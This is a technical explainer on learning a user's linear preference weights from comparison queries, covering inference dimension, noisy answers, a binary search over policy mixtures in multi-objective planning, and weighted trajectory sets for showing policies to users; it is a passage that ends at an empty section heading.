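For ratings that depend on three or more features, the inference dimension is infinite even with comparisons. The construction that proves it gives restaurant j the features (Mʲ, jMʲ, j²Mʲ), where M is a large number. A person with weights (1 − 2i², 4i, −2) then rates restaurant j at

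Mʲ × (1 − 2(j − i)²),

which is positive when j = i and negative for every other restaurant. Setting i = 0 gives a person who likes none of them. With M = 10 and three restaurants, the ratings are as follows.

| The person likes | Restaurant 1 | Restaurant 2 | Restaurant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −10 | −700 | −17,000 |
| only restaurant 1 | 10 | −100 | −7,000 |
| only restaurant 2 | −10 | 100 | −1,000 |
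| only restaurant 3 | −70 | −100 | 1,000 |

In every row, the distance from zero increases from left to right. So when a person compares two restaurants, the higher-numbered one wins only if the person likes it, and the comparison gives the same information as a label query about that restaurant. Each query of either kind therefore tests only one restaurant, and a person who likes none of them has to answer n queries, just as on the circle.

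The construction uses feature values that grow exponentially with the number of restaurants, and it puts some restaurants far closer to the boundary than others. Kane and colleagues show that ruling out either of these restores efficient labelling.

One condition is that each point takes a limited number of bits to describe. If there are d features and each is a whole number from 0 to N, the inference dimension is at most 16d log(4Nd). The proof starts with m points that have the same label, ordered from the closest to the boundary to the farthest, and considers the m − 1 steps from each point to the next. None of these steps leads toward the boundary. The steps have 2^(m−1) subsets, but the sum of each subset is a list of d whole numbers between −mN and mN, so there are at most (2mN + 1)^d different sums. Once m is large enough, two different subsets must have the same sum. Some step is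 the last one that belongs to only one of these two subsets. Rearranging the equal sums shows that the point this step leads to can be reached from the closest point using only earlier steps, each taken zero, one or two times. That point is therefore on the same side of the boundary as the closest one and at least as far away, so its label follows.

With thirty yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible items, and labels alone can require a query for each one. With both labels and comparisons, the bound is about 1.6 million queries, which is still more than anyone could answer. Even with other kinds of yes-or-no questions, the number needed would grow at least as fast as the square of the number of features.

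The other condition is a margin. If every point lies within distance ρ of the origin and at least γ from the boundary, order d log(ρ/γ) log n queries are enough, apart from smaller factors. Because the bound depends on the margin only through its logarithm, it rises slowly as the margin shrinks. In the bad construction, however, the ratio of the smallest rating to the largest shrinks exponentially as restaurants are added, so log(ρ/γ) grows at least in proportion to n and the saving disappears. When there are many features, even a large margin is not enough. Kane and colleagues construct n points in n + 1 dimensions, all with a margin of at least 1/8, that still take order n queries.

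### Typical pools

Restaurants whose features grow exponentially are unlikely to exist, so the worst case may have little bearing on ordinary data. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2020) replaces it with an average. Its average inference dimension is an upper bound g(n) on the probability that n randomly drawn points include none whose label follows from the others.

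They prove that g(n) falls as 2 to the power of minus n²/(d log d), up to a constant in the exponent, for distributions such as Gaussians that put few points very far out or very close to any one plane. The proof discards the third of the points closest to the boundary and the third farthest from it. With high probability, the ratings of the middle third don't differ by too large a factor, so the margin result of Kane and colleagues applies to them. Labelling n random points therefore takes on the order of d log² n queries in expectation, ignoring smaller factors in d.

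Hopkins and colleagues also checked whether the saving comes from the comparisons or from choosing which questions to ask. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball, reaching an error of ε takes roughly the following numbers of samples or queries, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

| | Random points | Chosen points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | d/ε | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) |
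| Labels and comparisons | at least 1/ε | d log(1/ε) |

Only combining comparisons with actively choosing the questions reduces the number of questions to a logarithm. Comparisons of random points are not enough. For example, if one boundary just touches the ball and a parallel one cuts off a small cap, every label and comparison is the same for both until a random point lands in the cap.

The algorithm behind the bottom-right entry divides the work between the two kinds of query. Subtracting two ratings cancels the constant b, so

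f(x) − f(y) = a · (x − y),

and a comparison of x and y amounts to a label query about the point x − y for a boundary through the origin. That is a much easier problem. According to *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025), earlier work had already shown that order d log(1/ε) labels are enough for boundaries through the origin under well-behaved distributions, but this breaks down for boundaries in general. So Hopkins and colleagues use comparisons to learn the weights a, arrange the points along that direction, and find the cut-off b by binary search with labels.

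### Wrong answers

All of these inferences rely on correct answers, and a single wrong comparison can misclassify a whole cone of points. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) studies a person who errs at random but gives the same answer each time a question is repeated. Repeating questions, as dueling bandit algorithms do to deal with noise, therefore doesn't help.

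Their method gets its redundancy from other points by comparing many pairs, then computes the order that contradicts the fewest answers. If every answer is correct with probability at least 1/2 + λ, then with high probability no point in this order is more than about log n places from its true position. The relative order of points that are far apart is therefore reliable. The algorithm keeps a small set of such points and draws its inferences from them. The resulting classifier either labels a point or leaves it unlabeled, and with high probability none of its labels is wrong.

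For a problem with inference dimension k, the upper bound on the number of queries still grows with k log(1/ε), but it also contains a factor of 1/λ¹⁰. That factor becomes about a million times larger when the reliability of the answers drops from 90% to 60%. The method may need far fewer queries in practice.

Comparisons help less when errors become more common near the boundary and between items of nearly equal rating, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. If answers approach coin flips linearly as the difference in rating shrinks, Hopkins and colleagues prove that some problems need order 1/ε queries even in the plane, so comparisons no longer give an exponential saving. Their main remaining advantage is that they let the algorithm avoid wrong labels by declining to answer.

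### Labelling everything or finding the best

A system that chooses on a user's behalf only has to find the best option, which can take far fewer queries than labelling every option. When the rating depends on price alone, the best of a million restaurants is either the cheapest or the most expensive, so one comparison finds it, whereas labelling them all can take 22 queries. The cut-off b, which only labels can locate, doesn't affect which option is best.

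Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, adapt the method of Kane and colleagues to find the best option using only comparisons. Suppose a road network has n segments, each with a hidden score for how much the driver dislikes it, and a route's score is the sum over its segments. Order n² log² n comparisons between routes are enough to find the route with the lowest score, even though there may be exponentially many routes. The bound holds for any collection of subsets of n items, although choosing the comparisons can take exponential time when the underlying optimization problem is hard.

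For general sets of points, the number of comparisons depends on conic dimension, a relative of inference dimension. *Balanced Voronoi Partitions, Self-Approaching Sequences, and Applications to Efficiently Navigable Graphs* (2026) notes that conic dimension has no upper limit, even in spaces with few dimensions. In the table above, for example, restaurant 1 is the best unless the person likes one of the others, so finding the best of n such restaurants takes n − 1 comparisons.

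That difficulty comes from having a fixed list of options. A planner that compares policies can avoid it by mixing policies at random to create new options to ask about. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) go further and ask people to compare hypothetical outcomes of a transplant policy, whether or not any real policy could produce them. Their algorithm first uses each answer to rule out some of the possible weights, then switches to a version of Cohen-Addad and colleagues' method, which guarantees convergence to the person's weights when the answers contain no errors. In their user study, the algorithm needed about 40 questions per participant.

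## Recovering a user's weights from policy comparisons

The method of Shao and colleagues estimates the user's preference vector from comparisons, rather than searching the list of policies for the user's favourite. An ordinary planning algorithm then computes the best policy for the estimated weights. The planner is given the decision process, so it can compute any policy's value vector without involving the user. It isn't given ε, the precision threshold within which the user calls two policies "indistinguishable".

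The method has four steps.

1. Find a benchmark policy that the user values reasonably highly.
2. Add policies until their value vectors, together with the benchmark's, cover every direction in which value vectors can vary.
3. Use comparisons to estimate what each added policy is worth as a multiple of the benchmark.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the weights, and compute the best policy for them.

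Only steps 1 and 3 involve questions.

### Choosing the policies to compare

For each of the k objectives, the planner computes a specialist, which is the policy that does best on that objective alone. The user compares the specialists one after another, keeping the one they prefer each time, and the last one kept becomes the benchmark. This takes k − 1 comparisons.

The benchmark's value matters because the planner measures everything else against it. If the user gave it a value of zero, the ratios would be meaningless. The specialists rule this out. Let v* be the personalized value of the user's best policy. That policy can't beat a specialist on the specialist's own objective, so the specialists' personalized values add up to at least v*, and at least one of them is worth v*/k or more. The user may overlook a difference of up to ε. If ε is at most v*/(2k), the benchmark is still worth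 at least v*/(2k), so no policy is worth more than 2k times the benchmark. (The argument needs all weights and rewards to be zero or positive.)

The driver has weights (1, 2), and the precision is now 0.1. The specialists are route A, with values (4, 1), and route B, with values (1, 3). The driver values A at 6 and B at 7, so B becomes the benchmark.

The other specialists can be redundant choices for step 2. Shao and colleagues give an example with four policies whose value vectors are (8, 4, 2), (1, 2, 3), (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) and (1, 3, 2). The first three are the specialists. The third vector is 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the second, so the planner could compute its personalized value from those of the other two, and a question about it would add no information. The fourth policy, which is not the best on any objective, supplies the missing information.

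The planner therefore takes a set of directions at right angles to all the value vectors chosen so far, finds the policy whose value vector extends farthest along any of them, forwards or backwards, and adds that policy. It stops when no policy's value vector extends in a new direction. For the driver, the only direction at right angles to (1, 3) is (3, −1). Route A's value vector extends about 3.5 units along it and route C's, (3, 2.5), extends about 2.1, so the planner adds A.

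Picking the farthest policy protects the estimate from the user's limited precision. Suppose the benchmark were worth (1, 0) and the added policy (1, 0.01). The driver would value them at 1 and 1.02 and call them indistinguishable. The planner would then treat them as equally good and give scenery zero weight. If the added policy were worth (1, 1) instead, the values would be 1 and 3, and the driver could easily tell them apart.

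Once the planner has a benchmark, the rest of this step doesn't depend on the user. There are only k possible benchmarks, so a planner with thousands of users has to do the geometric computation at most k times.

### A binary search over mixtures

The driver has already said that B is better than A. To find out how much better, the planner weakens B until the driver can no longer choose between them.

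It does this with the do-nothing policy, which stays in the starting state and earns zero on every objective. In route planning, that means not travelling. A policy that follows B with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays at home has the value vector 0.75 × (1, 3), so its personalized value is exactly three quarters of B's. If the driver had no clear preference between this mixture and A, A would be worth about three quarters as much as B.

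A could also be worth more than the benchmark, B. To test a ratio above 1, the planner weakens A instead. For a ratio of 4, it compares B with a policy that follows A one time in four. With two objectives, no ratio can exceed 2k = 4, so the search starts at 4.

| Ratio tried | Value on A's side | Value on B's side | Driver prefers | Range left for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 7 | B's side | 0 to 4 |
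| 2 | 3 | 7 | B's side | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | B's side | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | A's side | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5.25 | A's side | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 6 | 6.125 | B's side | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | 6 | 5.6875 | A's side | 0.8125 to 0.875 |
| 0.84375 | 6 | 5.90625 | neither | search ends |

The planner has access only to the first, fourth and fifth columns. Its estimate is 0.84375, and the true ratio is 6/7, or about 0.857. Reaching this estimate takes nine questions, including the comparison that made B the benchmark. One question is wasted because the planner asks the user to compare A and B again at a ratio of 1.

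### From ratios to weights

The planner sets the benchmark's value to 1 and writes one equation per policy:

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1
4w₁ + w₂ = 0.84375

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.139 and w₂ ≈ 0.287. The ratio w₂/w₁ is about 2.06, compared with a true ratio of 2. With these weights, A is worth 0.84, B is worth 1 and C is worth 1.13. The planner recommends C, the driver's best route, which the driver has never seen.

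With only three routes, two direct comparisons would find C faster than this method. But the number of questions this method needs depends on the number of objectives and the user's precision, not on the number of policies, so about nine questions would also be enough for the 59,049 policies of the ten-junction network.

The answers also remain useful when the options change. A fourth route worth (0, 4.2) beats C if the driver's ratio of scenery weight to speed weight is above 1.76. The two direct comparisons did not show whether it is, but the search narrowed the ratio to between 1.92 and 2.22, so the planner can choose the fourth route without asking another question.

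Setting B's value to 1 is a convention, since noiseless comparisons determine the weights only up to scale. Multiplying the weights and the precision by the same number leaves every answer unchanged. For example, a driver with weights (10, 20) and a precision of 0.1 gives the same answers as one with weights (1, 2) and a precision of 0.01. For both, the search takes four more questions than in the table and gives a ratio of 1.999.

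The planner can still measure value in units of the smallest difference the user can detect. Shao and colleagues suggest comparing the benchmark with slightly weakened copies of itself until the user stops noticing the difference. The driver stops noticing when the planner weakens B by about 1.4%, so B is worth about 70 of these units.

This doesn't make two users' weights comparable. Zilberstein and colleagues rescale each person's weights to sum to 1, then average them across many people. That gives everyone the same total weight, which is reasonable, but users' answers to comparison queries give no reason to choose this scale over another. Rescaling so that each person's favourite outcome is worth 1 would generally produce a different average.

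Without mixtures, comparisons may not even determine the ratios between weights. Cohen-Addad and colleagues study networks whose links have hidden weights that can be investigated only by comparing cuts, which are sets of links that split the network in two. Some networks have the same results in every comparison, although their weights are not multiples of each other. For example, adding links with tiny weights changes the network without changing the result of any comparison.

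### Mixtures as standard gambles

Health economists call this procedure the "standard gamble". To measure how bad a chronic illness is, they ask a patient to choose between living with it and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, a patient who is indifferent at p = 0.9 gives the illness a utility of 0.9. In the driver's case, B corresponds to full health, staying at home to death, and A to the illness. Finding the probability at which the preference flips measures how much better one option is than another, which a single answer can't show.

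This inference relies on expected-utility theory, in which a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Many experiments have found that people instead tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and that they are drawn to certainty.

To see what this would do to the estimates, suppose the driver weights probabilities according to a well-known curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 to choices about money:

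π(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

A probability of 0.5 then counts as 0.42, and one of 0.95 as 0.79. The driver undervalues every mixture that contains a high chance of B, so the planner has to raise that chance further before the driver values the mixture as much as A. The search stops at 0.977 instead of 0.844, and the estimated ratio of the weights falls from 2.06 to 1.57. The planner would still rank C above A and B, but it would also wrongly rank C above the fourth route, leaving the driver worse off by 0.4.

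Under this curve, policies of similar value look more alike than they are. If one policy is worth less than about a third of the other, they look more different than they are, because the search then ends at a small probability, which people overweight. Asking more questions doesn't help, since the driver would give the same distorted answers each time.

Expected-utility theory describes choices much better when both options are risky, so the planner could dilute both policies. For example, the planner could fix A's probability at 0.75 and find the probability of B that makes the driver indifferent. Under the same curve, that probability is 0.623. The value ratio is then 0.623/0.75, or 0.83, and the weight ratio is 2.12, which is close to the true ratio. But if the planner fixes A's probability at 0.5, the weight ratio comes out at 2.51, so A's probability needs to be chosen with some care.

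These figures come from a curve for average choices about money, and a driver's distortions could be larger or smaller. The distortion can also depend on how people are asked. In some experiments, it appears when people put a price on a gamble but largely disappears when they choose between a gamble and its average payoff. This is mildly encouraging for a method that asks only for choices.

### How many questions, and how good a policy

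Shao and colleagues prove that the whole method takes O(k log(k/ε)) comparisons. It makes k − 1 comparisons between specialists, then runs at most k − 1 binary searches, each taking O(log(k/ε)) questions. With six objectives and a benchmark worth 20 times the user's precision, this comes to at most 50 questions, which is a lot for one user but still feasible.

The guarantee on the quality of the resulting policy is much weaker. Their first theorem limits the loss, meaning the personalized value of the best policy minus that of the chosen one, to the order of

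(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3),

where d is the number of independent directions among the value vectors and is at most k. The factor is exponential in d because the proof lets the error from one poorly measured direction carry over into the next, growing by a factor of up to √k + 1 each time.

Their second theorem avoids this by ignoring some of the equations. The planner sets a cut-off δ and drops every policy that extends less than δ in a new direction. Ignoring those directions costs an amount proportional to δ, since no policy varies much along them. In the directions that remain, the error is proportional to ε/δ². A smaller cut-off reduces the first cost and increases the second. The two balance when δ is of order ε^(1/3), which gives a loss of order

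k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3).

The planner needs to know ε to set the cut-off, but it can estimate ε by comparing the benchmark with weakened copies of itself.

With k = 5 and ε = 0.001, the second bound is about 3.3 before constants, and the first is about 8,500. In a one-step problem with rewards of at most 1 and a weight vector of length 1, no policy can have a value above √5, or about 2.24, so a planner that always recommended doing nothing would satisfy both bounds. The constants grow as H^(4/3), where H is the number of steps in the decision process, and contain another factor of k^(2/3).

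Still ignoring constants, reducing the second bound to 0.1 would require a precision of about 0.00000003. Halving the bound requires a precision eight times finer. That would add only about three questions to each search, but precision is a property of the user, and the planner can't improve it by asking more questions.

The bound may be far too loose. For the driver it is about 2.1 before constants, which is more than the loss from choosing the worst route, yet the method found the best of the three. Shao and colleagues leave open whether the cube root is necessary, and describe a case that suggests it isn't. The benchmark is worth (1, 0, 0) and the added policies are worth (1, 1, 1) and (1, η, −η), where η is small. With η = 0.01 and an error of 0.01 in each ratio, the estimates of the second and third weights are off by about 0.5 each, in opposite directions. But the planner chose the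 policy worth (1, η, −η) because it extended farthest in its direction, so the second and third entries of every policy's value vector differ little. The two errors therefore nearly cancel, and every policy's estimated value is off by at most 0.024. The error in this case is proportional to ε, but nobody has shown that this holds in general.

Each answer rules out some weights, and the planner can compute, without relying on the theorem, the largest loss its chosen policy could have under any of the remaining weights. For the driver, that loss is zero because C is the best of the three routes for every ratio between 1.92 and 2.22.

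### What changed from bandits and active classification

Shao and colleagues assume that every answer is correct. Their planner therefore needs few questions, because it doesn't have to repeat them as dueling bandit algorithms do. But a single wrong answer can keep the search from ending. Suppose the driver misreads the question at a ratio of 0.5 and picks B's side. The planner then searches below 0.5, trying 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. The driver prefers A every time, because A is worth 6 and the mixture is never worth more than 3.5. The driver therefore never replies "indistinguishable", and the search never ends.

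The method takes the idea of inferring a linear rating from noiseless comparisons from active classification. Kane and colleagues proved that some lists of n items require on the order of n comparisons even when the rating is linear, and a decision process can have a very large number of policies. Shao and colleagues say this lower bound doesn't apply to their method because its value vectors all come from one decision process and because its planner can compare policies outside the original list.

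The planner needs fewer questions mainly because it can use mixtures of policies. A decision process with a single step and one action for each item can have almost any list of vectors as its value vectors, including a shifted and rescaled version of the restaurants in Kane and colleagues' construction. Without mixtures, the planner would face the same list and need as many questions as in that construction.

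Even with mixtures, finding the single best restaurant on the hard list can take many comparisons. The ratings grow exponentially along the list, so once they are rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, the gap between the best restaurant and the runner-up may shrink exponentially with n. Identifying the best one would then require an exponentially small ε, and log(1/ε) would grow in proportion to n. The method needs few comparisons because it only has to find a nearly best policy, and many restaurants on that list are nearly as good as the best.

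### A true zero, a known environment and linear preferences

The do-nothing policy must have zero value to the user, which is doubtful for a driver with a flight to catch. If staying at home has a value of −10 to the driver, even a small chance of it makes a mixture much worse. The search then stops at 0.9375, giving a weight ratio of 1.69, and the planner wrongly rejects the fourth route. If the user's loss from not travelling is known, the planner can include it as another objective and correct for it, but a loss left out can still distort the estimated weights.

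Shao and colleagues also suggest using the method to recommend coffee, with water as the do-nothing option. Diluting a coffee avoids probabilities and the distortions that come with them. But it assumes that a half-strength coffee is half as good, and many people like water better than diluted coffee.

Sometimes the planner can do without a zero. If the driver finds an even chance of A or C exactly as good as B, then

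0.5(4w₁ + w₂) + 0.5(3w₁ + 2.5w₂) = w₁ + 3w₂,

which gives a weight ratio of exactly 2. This works because B's value lies between those of A and C. The advantage of a true zero is that it lies below every other policy, so the planner can always weaken the better of two policies until they match.

The method also requires an accurate model of the environment. If none is available, Shao and colleagues propose learning one first and accepting the extra error. The effect of that error depends on whether the user judges policies by their true values or by the planner's estimates. Suppose the planner estimates A's speed at 4.5 when it is actually 4. A driver who knows the road judges A by its true speed, so the planner interprets the answers using the wrong value vector. It would then calculate a weight ratio of 2.32, even with an exact value ratio of 6/7. If the driver relies on the planner's estimates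 instead, the answers reveal the right weights, but the planner may then recommend a route that is worse than estimated.

Assuming linear preferences is partly a matter of convenience. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) notes that methods for learning non-linear preferences exist, but that optimization software often can't handle the result. Some structure in the preferences must still be assumed. Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people who agree only that more of each objective is never worse. Finding the outcome with the highest total utility for both can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

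The heart-transplant study tested how well linear weights predict people's choices. Each participant made ten more comparisons between random outcomes after their weights had been estimated. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% when comparisons that participants called too close were excluded. Most of the remaining errors were close calls, since accuracy rose from 80% to 93.6% when a wrong prediction counted as an error only if the predicted gap between the outcomes exceeded 0.1.

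Language models were also tested as predictors, using the answers and written explanations of the 13 participants who gave explanations. The best of these predictors was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights. This is decent evidence that linear weights are a useful summary of preferences, but it doesn't show that preferences are linear, because careless answers and small errors in the weights could hide a nonlinear preference.

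*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) covers linear preferences over several attributes and non-linear preferences over a single attribute, such as money. In both cases, the method keeps the set of utility functions that agree with the answers so far and designs the next comparison to shrink that set.

### Other ways to recover the weights

Binary search also works without a do-nothing policy if the planner can invent options freely. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) constructs pairs that differ by exactly the trade-off being tested. In the driver's case, each pair tests whether one more point of scenery is worth t fewer points of speed. The driver answers yes at t = 1, no at 3, yes at 1.67, no at 2.2 and yes at 1.91, so the weight ratio is between 1.91 and 2.2. These five questions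 give nearly the same range as the nine that used mixtures, but real roads may not offer such pairs of routes.

Their method takes O(m log(√m/ε)) comparisons to recover the weights of m objectives with an error of at most ε, the accuracy the planner aims for. This assumes that the user can detect any difference, however small. Zilberstein and colleagues show that every method needs at least order m log(1/ε) comparisons, so the number can't be reduced much further.

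The planner has to choose the pairs itself for this to work. Ge and colleagues give an example in which the first option in every pair is better on all objectives. Everyone with positive weights then gives the same answers, so the planner learns nothing about the weights, however many answers it collects.

They also extend the search to users who make random errors, by repeating each question and taking a majority vote. If neither option has a clear majority, the planner treats the two as equally good, much as it would after the reply "indistinguishable". Under the Bradley–Terry model, with six objectives and a target error of 0.05, the number of comparisons includes a factor of about 32,000. The driver's search needed few comparisons because a user with a sharp threshold answers reliably until the two options are almost equal, whereas with logistic noise the answers become nearly random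 long before that point.

Zilberstein and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with six objectives and 20 random sets of weights. Their own two-phase method and the binary search of Ge and colleagues needed almost the same number of questions when the answers were correct. When they added noise, the binary search lost the most accuracy, and the two-phase method had 30% less error. They therefore used the two-phase method with real people, who needed between 17 and 74 questions. Those who gave up did so after an average of 8.3 questions, fewer than the driver answered for only two objectives.

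Choosing the questions can also be slow, because methods that narrow down the set of possible weights may have to solve a hard optimization problem before each question while the user waits. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) computes a pool of solutions in advance and picks pairs from it. It keeps several estimates of the weights and uses how much they disagree to judge which pair would be informative.

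Precise weights matter only as far as they change the chosen policy. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their participants' weights and trained a heart transplant policy to maximize the resulting utility. In a simulation based on records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility of a planner given every future donor and patient in advance, while the current US policy achieved 66%. But a rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life achieved 92%. Years of life had the largest average weight, 0.37, so identifying only the most important objective would have been enough to obtain most of the benefit.

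## Showing a policy as a few weighted trajectories

A user can compare two policies only after understanding what each one does. A full policy is a table that gives an action for every state, and Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could judge a car's safety from a list of states and actions such as "turning left". *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that people can't review what a policy does in every possible state. A readable description therefore has to leave out most of the table.

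Single steps are easy to show, but a driver can't compare two turns without knowing where the route goes. Drivers can compare whole trajectories, but showing one random trajectory from each policy can favor the worse policy. Suppose one policy produces a trajectory worth 10 to the user 45% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, while another always produces a trajectory worth 4. The first policy has the higher personalized value, 4.5 against 4. But the user will prefer the second policy's trajectory in 55% of comparisons, so repeating the question makes the planner more likely to choose the worse policy.

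These answers still carry information about the user's weights. If the planner knows what each trajectory earns on every objective, a preference for one trajectory means its weighted total is higher. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, combine such answers with comparisons of policies and with demonstrations. In their simulated example, the user values one new policy 0.39 more than another. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so they didn't show which policy was better.

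More answers would narrow the range, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that, under two axioms, preferences between finite parts of trajectories determine preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories. However, the search for weights described earlier uses questions about mixtures, and a single trajectory can't show a mixture such as a 75% chance of the coastal route and a 25% chance of staying at home.

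### Weighted trajectory sets

Shao and colleagues propose showing each policy as a weighted trajectory set. With k objectives, this is a list of at most k + 1 trajectories, each with a weight, that meets three conditions:

- The weights are zero or positive and sum to 1.
- The policy could actually produce every trajectory in the list.
- The weighted average of the trajectories' totals equals the policy's value vector exactly.

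The second condition rules out impossible journeys, such as moving slowly through Manhattan and, a moment later, at 40 mph through New Orleans.

In the earlier airport example, travel time is the only objective, so driving needs only two trajectories, the 40-minute journey with weight 0.9 and the three-hour journey with weight 0.1. Their weighted average is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54 minutes, but the display also shows the risk of a three-hour journey. The subway needs only one trajectory, since it always takes 60 minutes.

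Real traffic would produce thousands of different journey times. Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points, so a short list with the same average always exists. On a line, the average of many points always lies between two of them (or on one of them). In a plane, any point inside a polygon also lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

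The proof also gives a way to shorten the list. While more than k + 1 trajectories remain, the planner takes k + 2 of them and finds a way to shift weight among them without changing the sum of the weights or the average on any objective. These conditions give k + 1 equations with k + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution always exists. The planner shifts weight in these proportions until a trajectory's weight reaches zero, then removes that trajectory.

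For example, suppose the road on a coastal drive can be clear or jammed, and the weather can be sunny or foggy. The drive scores 4 points for speed if the road is clear and 0 if it is jammed, and 4 points for scenery if the weather is sunny and 0 if it is foggy.

| Trajectory | Speed | Scenery | Probability | Shift | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam, fog | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Clear road, fog | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
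| Jam, sun | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Clear road, sun | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The shift leaves the averages unchanged at 1.6 for speed and 1.2 for scenery. It removes the perfect drive and leaves three trajectories, which is k + 1 for k = 2 objectives.

### Building the set one step at a time

The planner can't start from a complete list of trajectories, because the number of trajectories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 states and 50 steps, there could be around 10¹⁰⁰ trajectories. Shao and colleagues therefore compress the list while the trajectories are still short.

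1. Working backwards from the last step, compute the expected reward from every state for every number of remaining steps.
2. List the states that the policy can reach in one step. Give each of these one-step trajectories its probability as a weight, and value it at the reward earned so far plus the expected reward from there on.
3. If the list has more than k + 1 entries, compress it.
4. Extend every remaining trajectory by each possible next state, multiply its weight by the probability of that state, and compress again.
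5. Repeat step 4 until the trajectories reach full length.

The weighted average equals the policy's value vector at every stage, because the value of an unfinished trajectory already includes the expected reward of its remaining steps. The list never has more than (k + 1) × |S| entries, where |S| is the number of states. For H steps, the running time is

O(k⁴H|S| + kH|S|²).

The first term comes from the compressions and the second from computing the expected rewards. With 3 objectives, 100 states and 50 steps, this is about 1.9 million operations, ignoring constant factors.

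Shao and colleagues also describe a method that treats probability as a flow through a network with one layer per time step. It picks a path on which every link carries some flow, subtracts the smallest flow on that path from all its links, and records the path as a trajectory weighted by that amount. It repeats this until no flow is left. The list preserves the probability of every transition at every step, but it can contain as many trajectories as the network has links, so the planner still has to compress it. In the same example, this method takes about 20 times as many operations.

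### Rare events

Running the policy many times and showing the results with equal weights would be simpler, but Shao and colleagues object that such a sample can miss rare events. On the order of log k/ε² random trajectories are enough to bring every objective's average within ε of its true value, with high probability. For k = 3 objectives and ε = 0.1, that is about 110 trajectories, ignoring constant factors. If a car crashes once in 1,000 trips, a sample of 110 trips has a 90% chance of containing no crash. A car that crashes a tenth as often would probably look just as safe, so a user who cares only about safety would have no reason to prefer it.

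An exact set avoids this problem if safety is one of the objectives. Suppose each trajectory scores 1 for arriving without a crash and 0 otherwise. For the average to equal 0.999, the set must include crashes with a total weight of 0.001. If safety is not an objective, compression can remove every crash from the display.

Users also have to interpret the small weight correctly. On the Tversky–Kahneman curve used earlier, a probability of 0.001 counts as about 0.014, so the user would treat the crash as 14 times as likely as it is. An exact set may therefore lead users to exaggerate the risk, though they will probably ignore it if they see a random sample instead.

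### What an exact average leaves out

Shao and colleagues say that these sets can replace full policies in comparison queries "without compromising on feedback quality". This is correct under their assumptions, because a user who cares only about expected totals will value the set and the policy equally and so give the same answers about either.

For other users, the two can differ greatly. Suppose a policy has one objective and earns 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its average is 5 and its standard deviation is about 3.5. With one objective, a set can contain at most two trajectories, so the only displays with the right average are a certain 5, which has a standard deviation of 0, and an even chance of 0 and 10, which has a standard deviation of 5. The compression procedure can produce either one, depending on how it breaks a tie.

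A small change in the probabilities can change which display the user sees. When the low, middle and high outcomes have probabilities of 26%, 48% and 26%, the procedure removes the middle outcome and shows an even gamble between the two extremes. At 24%, 52% and 24%, it removes both extremes and shows a certain 5. The two policies are nearly identical, but a cautious user would clearly prefer the second display.

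This can reverse the user's answer. Suppose their satisfaction is the square root of the total. The original policy is then worth the same to them as a guaranteed 3.6, and the even gamble the same as a guaranteed 2.5. If the alternative is a guaranteed 3, this user should choose the policy but would reject the display. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that the properties of a user's utility can drastically change which solution is best. A cautious user already violates the assumption of linear preferences, so the estimated weights could be wrong even with a perfect display. Compression adds a separate error because the user judges a gamble that the policy doesn't offer.

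The planner could preserve the spread by adding the square of the total as another objective, which would require at most one more trajectory. In the example, the set would then keep all three outcomes at their original probabilities. But the algorithm needs rewards that add up step by step, and the square of a total doesn't unless each state also records the total so far, which could greatly increase the number of states. For a single feared outcome, a separate objective like the earlier one for missed flights is simpler.

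Trajectories can also reveal differences that don't appear in the value vectors. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a submarine that collects treasure and tries to save time. Two policies can have nearly the same value vector although one always goes left and the other always goes right. This matters if the waters on one side are hostile and no objective accounts for that. Among policies for a simulated hopping robot, the researchers found two with similar value vectors, one of which lunged forward while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. The difference was clear when they watched five episodes of each policy.

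Showing trajectories gives the user a chance to notice such things, but the compression procedure uses only totals. If a policy goes left half the time and right half the time, with the same totals either way, the set may contain only trajectories that go left. If the user rejects the policy because it goes left, the planner will wrongly treat the answer as information about treasure and time.

### Evidence from people

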